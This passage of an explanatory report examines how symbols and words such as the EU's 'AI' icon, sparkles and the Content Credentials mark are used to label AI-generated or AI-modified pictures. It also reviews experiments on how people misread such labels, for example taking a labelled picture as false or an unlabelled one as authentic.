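The number inside a triangle of arrows on plastic packaging identifies the type of plastic. Habib and colleagues mention the triangle as a symbol that came to mean recycling through years of use, although its parts do not make this obvious. Someone who has learned that meaning has good reason to read the numbered version as "recyclable", even if no local plant accepts that plastic. This mistake makes the manufacturer look better, and greater familiarity with the recycling symbol would reinforce it.

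Some European broadcasters use the letters "PP" to tell viewers that a programme contains product placement, meaning that a company paid for its product to appear. The initials help only viewers who know the English term, and the same letters on a yoghurt pot stand for polypropylene. Like "AI", "PP" refers to a subject without explaining what happened.

Norway's mark is the closest to a label for AI-modified pictures. Since July 2022, Norway has required advertisers to mark pictures in which they have changed the shape, size or skin of a person's body. The mark uses the Norwegian words for "retouched person", so it names both the kind of change and what was changed. The rule applies whatever tool the advertiser used, so a picture in which an editor slimmed a model's waist by hand needs the same mark as one altered with AI. An AI mark shows that AI was used but leaves viewers to guess what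 it changed.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The table compares the three marks with the most detailed results.

| | AdChoices | California toggle | Radura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood without words? | Rarely: 6 of 280 people expected advertising choices | Partly: people saw a choice, but not one about privacy | Rarely: 95.8% of Chileans did not know it |
| Common wrong meaning | More advertisements, or advertising space for sale | A working switch | A sign of quality or safety |
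| Did the mistake help the company? | Yes, if people avoided opting out | Yes, if people were afraid to click | Yes, if people bought the food because of it |
| Did understanding rise with use? | Recognition rose in Europe, but understanding stayed low | Too few companies used it | Familiarity with irradiation stayed at about 50% |

An AI mark has some advantages over these earlier marks. AdChoices and the toggle help people only if they click and then work through a page of settings, while a buyer who understands the mark on the apartment photograph gets the main message without clicking. She also starts with some idea of what AI is, whereas most of the Chileans had never heard that producers use radiation to preserve food.

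But knowing the word may help less than it seems to. "Ad" and "choices" are ordinary English words, yet nearly half of the people who saw them together thought of buying advertising space. People could likewise recognize the letters "AI" but misunderstand what the label means, or they could take the letters for a button, as they did with the regulator's toggle.

When people misread the earlier marks, whoever displayed them tended to benefit, but misreading an AI mark could help or harm the company displaying it. An estate agent gains if buyers think AI has checked the photograph, and loses if they think the apartment does not exist. Agents who fear the second misreading have a reason to make the mark as small as the rules allow. AdChoices is a discouraging precedent, since companies shrank it to 13 pixels and often left it out.

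Habib and colleagues recommend putting words beside any new icon, then testing whether people still need the words once the icon is widespread. By that advice, the estate agent should use the EU icon that includes "MODIFIED" until tests show that people understand the one with only the letters "AI".

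## Which image or word can stand for AI?

Designers who need a mark for AI usually choose sparkles, a robot, a brain, the letters "AI" or plain words. Some use "CR", a mark that leads to a record of a file's history. All of these have other uses, and people who see one on the apartment photograph may think of those first. The photograph itself gives them little help. According to Aarhus University's *AU professor leads development of new EU code*, a Danish government report from 2025 concluded that Danes do no better than random guessing at telling whether AI made an image.

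### Sparkles

Sparkles, usually drawn as one or more four-pointed stars, are probably the most widespread symbol for AI in software. Fast Company Middle East's *How the sparkles emoji took over AI* lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini chatbot, Adobe Photoshop's image filler, the writing assistant Grammarly and the website builder Wix among the products that use them. In its design system, Cloudscape (2024), Amazon Web Services describes the sparkle as the consolidated symbol for generative AI features. It suggests using the sparkle alone where AI is the main or only function, such as on an "Ask AI" button.

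Most companies use the sparkle to mean "an AI tool is available here". A buyer who knows it from other apps might tap the sparkle on a photograph of an apartment, expecting to redecorate the room, and not learn whether the sofa in the picture was AI-generated. The web designer Vitaly Friedman argues in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) that the sparkle is probably too ambiguous for a legal disclosure because it often means "AI-powered feature" and not "AI generated this content".

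The sparkle is even less clear to people who don't know this convention. Kate Kaplan of the Nielsen Norman Group, which researches how people use software, studied what users think it means. The Digital Insider's *The Proliferation and Problem of the ✨ Sparkles ✨ Icon* quotes her finding that participants generally agreed it stood for something a little special but were less sure what was special or why. Kaplan called this "sparkle ambiguity" and reported "widely and wildly varied interpretations". Neko Neko2's *Product Design Commentary #2*, a reader's notes on her article, mentions Plane Finder (flight tracking), Ulta (cosmetics) and Google Meet (video calls) as apps where the sparkle's meaning is unclear.

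Neither account gives the number of participants or the share who thought of AI. The study is also about symbols for app features, so it is only indirect evidence about labels on pictures. Still, "something special" would be a misleading message in a property listing, because a buyer might take the sparkle as praise for the apartment or think someone had just cleaned or renovated it. As with the plant symbol on irradiated food, the misreading would help the seller.

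Some companies use sparkles for both tools and content. Red Hat, a business software company, puts them on edit buttons, filters and search boxes. It also has a sparkle icon for information that AI has partly or completely generated, and another for errors that AI has found or helped to find. In its design guidance, Red Hat adds that users need text as well as an icon.

Seeing the sparkle more often may not help people recognize it as a label for AI-generated content. With every new "Ask AI" button, people learn to associate the sparkle with a tool, which makes it harder for them to learn that it can also mark a finished picture.

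### Robots and brains

Robot icons mostly stand for chatbots and assistants, such as GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. The design library Shape of AI questions whether people could tell several robot icons apart at 24 by 24 pixels. It finds no set convention for AI symbols and suggests that sparkles may be the safest choice for now. That advice is for companies that want users to find a feature again. Users can learn what a button does by trying it, even if they don't know why it has a sparkle on it, but someone who sees a label for a few seconds can't learn its meaning that way.

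A robot symbol would work better for the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot than for the duty to label a picture. In an apartment listing, it could suggest a robot vacuum cleaner or a home full of automatic devices.

A brain could stand for learning, memory, medicine or a quiz. An illustration on the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) shows a brain on a screen with an "AI" icon. The one on the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) combines a brain with a robotic arm and a computer processor. Neither illustration uses the brain alone to convey AI, and a mark in the corner of a photograph has no room for the extra images.

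### The CR mark

Content Credentials are a signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it changed. The letters "CR" in a small rounded shape show that a file has this record, which people can open to read the details. Adobe is one of the companies behind the system.

The "CR" mark does not mean "made with AI". Cameras can also write these records, so the mark may appear on a genuine photograph. An estate agent could publish the empty room and the furnished one with the same mark, and only buyers who opened the records would learn which picture AI had changed. The letters also don't abbreviate anything that most people are likely to know, and some viewers might think of copyright when they see them next to a photograph.

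The strength of Adobe's icon is the record linked to it, which could show, for example, that AI added a sofa to a room but did not change the walls. In December 2025, the experts drafting the EU Code listed the icon among their models for an interactive EU icon.

In a written contribution to the drafters of the Code, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc proposed a label, similar to a quality label, that would hold data on how AI had been used and on the safeguards in place to make sure the content is sincere. Such a label would indicate something about whether people can trust the content, and the drafters of the final Code explicitly kept that message out of the EU icons.

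### How the EU chose the letters "AI"

In December 2025 the drafters proposed a common icon based on a two-letter abbreviation, which publishers could adapt to their own language, such as "KI" in German or "IA" in French. The icon would distinguish fully AI-generated from AI-assisted content. One of the drafters' example designs, made with a single prompt to the free version of ChatGPT, had the letters "AI" in two colours. Another, from a design studio, used "AI-H" for content that people and AI had made together.

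Three months later, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) dropped the national letters and made the English "AI" the main element of every icon or label. It included two sample icons from the European Commission. Bontcheva and colleagues called them "rough first iterations" and said they would "preferably test" icons and additional text before the final version, which appeared on 10 June 2026 with the three icons now in use.

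| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | "AI" or a national equivalent, such as "KI" or "IA" | "AI" in English | "AI" in English, unless national language law prevents it |
| Information on AI's role | Two categories, which the icon had to show | Optional words, such as "Made by AI" or "Manipulated with AI" | Encouraged words, such as "generated" or "modified" |
| Contrast with the background | High, but with no figure | At least 4.5 to 1 | No fixed ratio |

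Anja Bechmann, who chaired the group working on labels, told Aarhus University that the designers had to avoid creating unnecessary distrust. They also had to decide how much information to include, because research shows that people ignore labels with too much. This may be why the drafters settled on a short mark, to which publishers can add words or a *second layer* of details that opens when someone clicks on or points at the mark.

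IBM's Carbon design system already had an "AI" label for form fields, tables and dashboards, and Friedman considers the EU icon similar to it. One version of the label opens a panel with an explanation. There the letters mark something that AI has produced, which is closer to the meaning the EU wants than a sparkle on a button. But people who are used to clicking on the label may be puzzled when nothing happens on a printed advertisement or a saved picture.

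### What the design rules leave open

Companies that sign the European Commission's final Code can use an EU icon or design their own. Either way, Measure 1.1 requires the capital letters "AI" to be the main visual element, which rules out a sparkle, a robot or "CR" as the only mark. The two letters must be the same height and keep their proportions when resized. The Code sets no minimum size and lets publishers choose the colour, typeface and contrast, as long as people can read and recognise the label.

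The March draft was stricter about contrast, with a minimum ratio of 4.5 to 1. A *contrast ratio* compares how light the letters and the background are, and ranges from 1 to 1 for identical shades to 21 to 1 for black on white. The European Commission offers each icon in black, in white and in half-transparent versions of both. Half-transparent black over a pure white wall, a common background in apartment photographs, becomes a medium grey with a ratio of about 4 to 1 against the white. This would have narrowly missed the draft's minimum. Under the final rules, the estate agent has to judge whether the mark is legible.

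It makes sense to let companies vary the mark's colour and size, because a white mark disappears on a white background and a size that suits a poster would cover half the picture on a phone. But companies that can choose the size may make the mark too small, as AdChoices shows. Variety could also make the mark harder to learn, because the letters "AI" may be the only thing that two compliant labels have in common.

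Publishers who design their own label are encouraged to explain publicly what it means, including any differences in meaning between contexts. Few viewers are likely to look up the explanation, so a publisher would do better to give the label one meaning everywhere.

### One abbreviation for many languages

A drawing can work for people who don't know the local language, but an abbreviation loses part of this advantage because it varies between languages. Artificial intelligence is "KI" in German, "IA" in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, "MI" in Hungarian and "UI" in Slovenian. To software designers, "UI" also means "user interface". The letters "AI" also spell ordinary words in some languages. In Italian, "ai" means "to the", and in French it is part of "j'ai" ("I have"). These meanings are unlikely to mislead anyone who sees two capital letters on a photograph.

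Using each country's own abbreviation for AI would probably make the mark easier to understand at first sight, as familiar letters did for the acetaminophen icons. A German who has only read about "KI" might have trouble understanding "AI", although many Germans also know the English abbreviation from product names and the news.

A single abbreviation is better for content that crosses borders. If a Spanish agent advertised an apartment to buyers from Germany, Hungary and Sweden with "IA" on the photograph, they would have to guess what the letters mean, and they would then see different letters on websites at home. If every label used "AI", each sighting would help them learn the same mark. The final Code prioritizes this uniformity. Signatories may use the letters of the national language only if English is incompatible with national laws on the use of languages in commercial or administrative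 matters.

Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, has already produced its own version. *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content* presents icons whose texts AKOS translates as "AI", "AI CREATED" and "AI MODIFIED". AKOS says it was responding to the needs of the wider public and wanted to make labelling in Slovenian easier and more consistent. The icons help Slovenians who read little English, but they add a second set of marks in a small country whose residents also see a lot of foreign content. If other regulators follow, people in the EU could end up with different letters in different countries, an approach the drafters abandoned in March.

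### Rules outside the EU

Other governments have introduced labelling duties at about the same time. Friedman lists four of them:

- **China** has required visible tags and watermarked metadata since 1 September 2025.
- **South Korea** has required labels on deepfakes since 22 January 2026. Fines are roughly $20,000 per violation, with a one-year grace period before enforcement.
- **India** has required platforms to label "synthetically generated information" since 20 February 2026. They must also take down most harmful deepfakes within three hours.
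- **California** has had its own AI transparency law in force since 2 August 2026, the day on which the EU duties began.

None of these governments has to follow the EU's choice of letters. A company that publishes the same advertisement in Europe and Asia therefore has to check both sets of rules, and may have to add a second mark or make separate versions. Two marks that mean the same thing could confuse viewers, who may assume that the meanings differ.

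India's legal term also shows that a label does not have to name AI. "Synthetic" describes the result instead of the technology, so it avoids the problem of different abbreviations for AI. But people may associate the word with fabrics or chemicals before they think of pictures. Taken literally, it also covers computer-generated film scenes that artists made by hand.

### What the EU's user test found

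Before publishing its icons, the European Commission had various designs tested with people in several Member States. The tests measured trust, perceived authenticity, how well people noticed and recognised the icons, and whether they found them understandable. According to the annex to the Commission's Code, all the designs scored high on noticeability and "reliability", but versions with a clear text label, such as "modified", did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants also said that explicit text made it clearer what kind of content they were seeing. The Commission therefore added icons with "GENERATED" and "MODIFIED" to the basic one.

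This result agrees with the research on California's privacy link, in which the words conveyed most of the meaning. It is the most direct evidence available on the EU icons, but it is limited because the annex gives no percentages, sample sizes, question wording or list of countries. The European Commission promised to publish the findings and method, but neither appeared to be public in early December 2026.

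Without the numbers, nobody can tell whether the icons would pass a comprehension test. With 1,000 people in each group, an increase from 40% to 50% understanding would be highly statistically significant, yet both icons would fall well short of 67%. How the testers measured understanding also matters, because people who say a label is clear may still be wrong about what it means.

The two public descriptions of the results also differ. The annex mentions better noticeability and clarity, but the European Commission says on its web page about the icons that a text label improved performance "across all measures". If those measures include trust, it is unclear what counted as an improvement. Viewers could trust the label, the publisher or the labelled picture more, and greater trust in the picture would be an odd result to count as an improvement for a deepfake warning.

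People may notice an icon with "MODIFIED" next to "AI" more easily because it is larger than the basic two-letter icon, not because of the word itself. Testers could check this by enlarging the basic icon to the same size. Participants who know they are evaluating icons also look for them, so "high noticeability" in such a test would not show that people notice the icon while scrolling.

The words on the published icons are English, and the annex does not specify whether people in other countries saw them in English or in translation. If they saw translations, the results may overstate how well people understand the published versions. If they saw English, an average could hide a country where few people understood "MODIFIED". A breakdown by country would be the most useful part of the full study for anyone choosing between "AI" and national abbreviations.

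### Plain words

Words are the strongest candidate so far, but someone still has to choose which ones. EU law refers to content that AI has "generated or manipulated". In March the drafters suggested "Manipulated with AI" as a possible label, and by June they had replaced "manipulated" with "modified". "Modified" sounds more neutral than "manipulated", which in everyday English suggests an intention to deceive. An estate agent, for example, would be unlikely to want "manipulated" next to a virtual sofa.

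The words around "AI" matter too. "Made by AI" suggests little human authorship, while "Generated with AI" suggests that someone used it as a tool. In Slovenia, AKOS chose "created", which people also use for human work. None of these phrases shows the buyer what AI did to the apartment, but "Furniture added with AI" would. The Code encourages signatories to disclose what AI has modified, in words or with a pictogram.

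Longer labels need more space and have to be translated. As a compromise, publishers can make the basic icon part of a phrase. The European Commission's example is a deepfake video with the words "voices generated with" followed by the "AI" icon. An Italian broadcaster could translate the words and keep the icon, so that local viewers learn what AI did and foreign viewers still see the familiar letters. Because the letters complete a phrase about the content, they are also harder to mistake for a chatbot button.

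The March draft similarly suggested that the details in the second layer could appear in English, with a translation tool for all the languages of the Member States. The final Code leaves a task force to develop this layer. Friedman recommends a simpler solution, pairing any icon with plain text such as "AI-generated".

Words don't help people who can't read them, such as young children. Signatories must consider children, elderly people and others with limited language or digital skills, and must make labels readable by screen readers, which speak the text aloud for blind users. A screen reader could say "AI modified this picture", which takes about two seconds to hear and would be clearer than reading out only the icon's letters.

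### Sounds

Radio programmes, phone calls and podcasts often have nowhere to show letters. The Code requires them to begin with a short spoken statement in plain language, in English or the language of the content. The statement should disclose that the audio is artificial. A spoken notice is easier to design than an icon because it can use a whole sentence.

Signatories may instead use an *earcon*, a short sound that stands for a message, such as the tone that announces a new email. No melody resembles AI, so an earcon is as arbitrary as the radiation trefoil. The drafters allow it only alongside measures that explain it, such as public information campaigns or repeated notices. They don't require such measures for the letters "AI", although people who don't know the abbreviation would need an explanation just as much.

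## How do people interpret AI labels?

Many people take an AI label as a hint about whether the content is true, although the label only discloses how it was made. Researchers have tested AI labels on more than 20,000 people, but few studies measured *comprehension*, which is whether people know what the label refers to. Most measured *persuasion*, which here covers how much people believe labelled content and whether they would share it.

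People can understand an AI label and still be persuaded by the content it marks. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers labeled the messages as written by an AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whichever author was named. A label can also affect people who misunderstand it. For example, a buyer who thinks "AI" means "scam" will distrust a labeled apartment photograph.

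### Real and AI-made pictures beside true and false claims

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,354 people in April 2025, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Everyone saw the same 24 imitation social media posts, each with a picture and a short caption. Six posts combined an AI-made picture with a true claim, such as Lady Gaga appearing in the series *Wednesday*. Six combined a real photograph with a false claim, such as a new animal species taking over at Chernobyl. The remaining twelve paired AI pictures with false claims and real photographs with true ones. After each post, participants said whether they thought the claim was true.

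One group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" in the top-right corner of every AI picture. For a third group, the researchers deliberately mislabelled one in three pictures, leaving the label off some AI pictures and putting it on some real photographs.

The results mostly fitted the idea that people used the label as a shortcut for "false". In that case, they should have believed labelled posts less and unlabelled posts more, whether or not the claims were true. If labels had instead made people think harder about the truth, people should have judged the claims more accurately. The table compares the groups that saw labels with the group that saw none, except in the first row, which compares labelled and unlabelled pictures.

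| Claim and picture | What changed with labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | More people rejected the claim: 84.9% with a label, 82.1% without |
| True claim, AI picture | Fewer people believed the claim (odds about a fifth lower) |
| False claim, real photograph | Fewer people rejected the claim (odds about a seventh lower) |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear difference |

The odds are recalculated from the results of the researchers' statistical model. Lowering the odds by a fifth would reduce a share of 50% to about 44%, and lowering them by a seventh would reduce 70% to about 67%.

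Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall, using *sensitivity*, d′ = z(H) − z(FA). H is the share of true claims that a person believes, FA is the share of false claims that the person believes, and z converts each share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a sensitivity of 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A typical participant believed roughly 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones without labels, compared with 40% and 25% with them. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it suggests that labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although many people hope labels will protect them from misinformation.

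The instructions may have encouraged the shortcut. They asked participants to identify posts with false claims, and then mentioned that the platform labels pictures that might be AI-generated. Participants may reasonably have assumed that the label was there to help with the task. People scrolling through a real feed have no such task, so they might pay less attention to the label or draw other conclusions from it.

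However, people made the same connection without the task. Before the survey, the researchers held five online discussions with 18 people. Many thought AI labels would help uncover misinformation, and half said they would view a picture more negatively if it had one. In the survey, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. Some of them may have wanted labels because they expected them to uncover misinformation, which labels cannot do.

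### What people think the words mean

Research on how people interpret AI labels began with the labels' wording. *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* (Eastwood, 2023) describes an experiment by Ziv Epstein and colleagues with more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each participant got one of nine terms, read descriptions of 20 types of content and decided which ones the term applied to.

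People associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. They did not closely associate "edited", "synthetic" or "not real" with either kind of content.

These results support putting the letters "AI" in a label, and they suggest that "synthetically generated", the term used in India's rules, would be harder to understand. They also show that a word that works in one language can fail in another. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, whereas speakers of English, Portuguese and Spanish associated it with automation.

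Sorting descriptions, like taking a multiple-choice test, is easier than explaining a label from scratch, and it does not show what else people infer from the label. For example, someone can correctly apply "AI generated" to a computer-made picture and still think that what it illustrates must be untrue.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, asked people more directly what they had learned from a label. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had one of several labels. People who saw a label rated how much it had helped them understand how the content was made and whether it was true.

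The "AI-generated" label did well at its main job of helping people understand how the content was made. For this purpose, people rated it 0.38 standard deviations more helpful than "False" and 0.65 more helpful than "Misleading". (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically differ from the average.) But on average they also said it helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true. In the second experiment, they rated it 0.21 standard deviations higher than "Misleading" on this question, although only "Misleading" is about truth. Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so people who took the "AI-generated" label to mean "false" had no chance to discover their mistake.

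### The assumption that AI did everything

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, studied why such labels make people suspicious. In March 2024 they showed 3,003 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ten news headlines, some written by people and some by AI. One group saw no labels. The others saw a label on every AI-written headline, but the researchers gave them different explanations of what "AI-generated" meant:

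- **No explanation.** Participants had to work out the meaning of the label for themselves.
- **Weak.** A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved the clarity and style.
- **Medium.** A journalist chose the topic and provided sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- **Strong.** AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

Without an explanation, the label reduced ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 0.10 points on six-point scales. With the strong explanation, it reduced them by 0.08 points. With the weak and medium explanations, it had no significant effect. People given no explanation therefore reacted as though AI had written the whole article.

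Their direct answers were consistent with this. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, people who got no explanation gave an average rating of 5.11 to the statement that AI wrote the whole article and 3.29 to the statement that AI selected the topic. Most seem to have imagined that a person chose the topic and AI wrote the article.

This design separates comprehension from persuasion unusually well. All the labelled groups saw the same headlines and labels, so only people's understanding of the label could explain the differences. The study also shows that people can misunderstand an AI label even if they know exactly what the words "AI-generated" mean, because they still have to guess how much of the work AI did.

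### How much labels change belief

AI labels usually have a small effect on belief. The table shows how much a label lowered people's ratings of whether something was accurate or had really happened. Each change is a percentage of the rating scale's range, so the experiments can be compared.

| Experiment | People in the experiment | What the label was on | Drop in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, 2023 | 1,976 Americans | True and false headlines | About 4% |
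| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | 3,003 Americans and Britons | True and false headlines | About 2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 3,861 British adults | One article about a basic income | About 4% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2025 | 877 Instagram users in Germany | AI-made pictures | About 9% |

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) is the best guide to a whole population because the researchers chose participants at random from addresses in Great Britain. Most other researchers relied on people who sign up for online surveys. Participants read an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence crediting ChatGPT and a round "AI" icon, so this is one of the closest tests of a symbol like the EU's. The icon always appeared with the sentence, so the experiment did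 not measure the effect of the icon alone.

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and people's interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It did not significantly change their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation.

Wang and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short introduction to generative AI before they read the article. They expected this to make people more suspicious of the label, but it had the opposite effect. The results imply that the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people without the introduction and only about 0.08 among those with it. At the time, 53% of the people who got the introduction had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or were unsure, so unfamiliarity may have caused part of the distrust. If so, that part could have weakened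 since.

The label's wording can matter as much as its presence. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average rating from the 50th to about the 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. In Altay and Gilardi's 2023 experiment, marking false headlines as "False" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.56 points, compared with 0.17 for the AI label. People treat "AI-generated" as a weaker reason for doubt than "false".

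Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no such gap in Germany. Their "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels lowered belief almost equally, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. They suggest that people may treat any label as a general signal to be careful, without thinking much about its wording. But the "Misleading" label also disclosed in small print that AI had generated the picture, so the two labels were more alike than their headings.

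AI labels have less effect on what people intend to do. In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, "AI-Generated" did not significantly change whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, reached the same conclusion with ten label designs that varied in tone, colour and icon, position, and level of detail. They assigned 911 people to one of the designs or to a group without labels. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or edited the content. People's trust in the label itself depended on its design, but with about 83 people per group, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences between designs.

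A disclosure mark can succeed without changing how much people share a picture, since they may know it is AI-made and share it because it is funny. Unchanged sharing would be a failure only if the mark was meant to stop misleading pictures from spreading.

### What people assume when there is no label

Labels can also change how people judge the unlabeled content around them. Research on fact-checking has found that when some false stories carry a warning, people believe the unmarked ones more, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain to participants how they apply the warnings.

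Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. Their participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six with AI-made pictures and six with real news photographs. In the groups with labels, only three of the six AI pictures were labelled. People in these groups were slightly more likely than those who saw no labels to think the events in the unlabelled pictures had happened. The increase was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the drop that a label caused for the picture it was on.

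Such an effect could cancel out the benefit of labelling if few fakes get a label. If each label lowered belief in one fake by 0.09 and raised belief in every unlabelled fake by 0.019, five unlabelled fakes for every labelled one would be enough to offset the benefit. The real balance is probably better, because the increase was clear for real photographs (0.024), where more belief is welcome, but smaller and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011). The experiment was too small to show whether the two increases differ.

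Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in belief in unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. The difference may be due to the medium. A picture can seem to prove that something happened, so whether it is a photograph matters more than who wrote a headline, which proves little either way. But the two experiments could easily have missed a small effect.

Participants in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues seem to have used missing labels as evidence without fully trusting the labels. Among people who saw only correct labelling, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures. The question may have suggested this answer, but the result shows that people readily doubt a labelling system when asked about it. This group still believed more false claims beside real photographs than people who saw no labels.

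How people interpret a label may also depend on what else they expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI made people trust it less only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Similarly, if one of six photographs in a listing has an "AI" mark, a buyer may trust that photograph less and the other five more.

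### When distrust is reasonable

Researchers often describe lower belief in true but labelled content as an unwanted side effect. Arguably, though, people are right to be more careful, because an AI-made picture of an event, unlike a photograph, is not evidence that the event took place.

An AI label can lower a viewer's belief in a claim even if she understands the label perfectly and does not think that it means "false". Suppose, for example, that half of the claims in a feed are true, and that a fitting photograph accompanies 80% of the true claims but only 40% of the false ones. Two thirds of the claims with a fitting photograph are then true (40 out of every 60). AI can make a fitting picture for any claim, so a viewer who learns that a picture came from AI should ignore it, and her belief in the claim should fall from 67% to 50%.

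She would be misreading the label only if her belief fell further than this, for instance to 40%. Even that could be reasonable if people use AI pictures more often for false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen no good reason for a real news story to come with an AI picture. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare labelled posts with posts making the same claims without a picture, which this survey did not include. The survey therefore shows that labels lower belief in true claims, but not that people misunderstood the labels.

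In a 2023 experiment, Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on some headlines that people had written, and these lost about as much belief as AI-written ones. The doubt disappeared once people learned that AI had only polished the style. They had wrongly guessed that the label meant nobody had supervised the article. A lack of supervision would be a sensible reason for doubt, but the label doesn't show whether anyone supervised the work.

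People may understand an AI label and still disapprove of the use of AI. For example, an estate agent can expect some buyers to dislike a virtual sofa. In the discussion groups, some participants said that AI pictures would make a company look less credible, for example because they would rather support human artists. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-made news pictures. People reacted more favourably if the publisher explained that it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than if it had done so to save money. Even so, they trusted the publisher less than when it used photographs.

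Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that public platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content. If labels lowered trust, that would be a serious drawback if people had misunderstood them, but it would not defeat the argument if people were informed and chose to trust less.

### Five misreadings

Critical confusions are misreadings that could lead to harm, a definition that needs adapting for AI labels. A reasonable rule is to call a misreading critical if it leaves people worse off than if they had seen no label. The experiments and the earlier marks suggest five misreadings to test for:

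1. **The content is false.** The evidence for this misreading is strong but indirect. People believe labelled claims less even when the claims are true, and they say that the label helps them judge truth. The answer "this picture may not show something that happened" should count as correct, because a deepfake label exists to convey that caution. "This news is a lie" is wrong. It is a critical confusion on news, health advice or emergency information, where disbelief could stop people from acting on something true. On the apartment photograph, it costs the buyer a viewing and the agent a customer, so it can count as an ordinary error.

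2. **Someone has checked the content.** Altay and Gilardi asked whether "AI-generated" meant that AI had fact-checked the article, and the average answer was 3.63, slightly on the side of disagreement. The answers varied widely, however. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about three in ten people agreed at least a little. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a study by Feng and colleagues of marks for a file's origin, in which participants confused the credibility of the content with that of the mark. This should always count as a critical confusion, because it turns a reason for caution into a reason for trust. Few people may make the mistake, but they are the ones whom a label on a deepfake would harm.

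3. **No person was involved.** This has the best evidence, because Altay and Gilardi changed people's understanding of the label and saw the effect on belief disappear. Complaints from photographers suggest the same problem with pictures. In 2024, Meta put "Made with AI" on photographs, including some with only minor AI edits such as an extended background. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* reports that users objected and Meta revised the label. The misreading can damage a photographer's or journalist's reputation, but it mostly makes viewers a little too careful. It should count as wrong without being critical. A more precise label might prevent it, though that depends on whether people can tell degrees of AI use apart.

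4. **Unlabelled content is authentic.** The evidence is mixed, with small effects for pictures and none detected for headlines. The belief is wrong even apart from the law's exceptions, because some people will ignore the rules. Pictures can also show things that do not exist without any help from AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media, instructs its reviewers to record separately whether a post probably came from generative AI or from other techniques, such as game footage or architectural walkthroughs. An agent could furnish a room with ordinary 3D software and need no AI label. The misreading should count as critical, because people who hold it trust unlabelled fakes more than they would if labels did not exist. But an ordinary comprehension test cannot detect it, so testers need an extra question about a picture that has no symbol.

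5. **The mark opens an AI tool.** No published experiment on AI labels appears to have tested this one. The experiments mostly used whole words such as "AI-Generated", which look less like a button than two letters do, and they asked about belief instead of what a tap would do. The case for testing it rests on the many apps that use "AI" for their own features, and on the Californians who mistook a privacy icon for a working switch. A buyer who thinks the letters will open a chatbot learns nothing about the sofa, but she is no worse off than if the mark were missing. The misreading should therefore count as wrong but not critical.

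## Can a symbol show how much AI was involved?

A mark with words can separate content that AI made from content that AI only changed. There is much less evidence that a mark could show finer degrees of AI involvement. Finer degrees would be useful because many people who see "AI-generated" assume that AI did nearly all the work. But the publisher has to choose the right level, and viewers have to understand it as the publisher meant it.

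### Levels of danger

Makers of warning signs have tried for decades to show how serious a hazard is. In the American ANSI Z535 system, DANGER means a hazard will kill or seriously injure people who do not avoid it. WARNING means it could do so, and CAUTION means it could cause a minor or moderate injury. The usual colours are red for DANGER, orange for WARNING and yellow for CAUTION.

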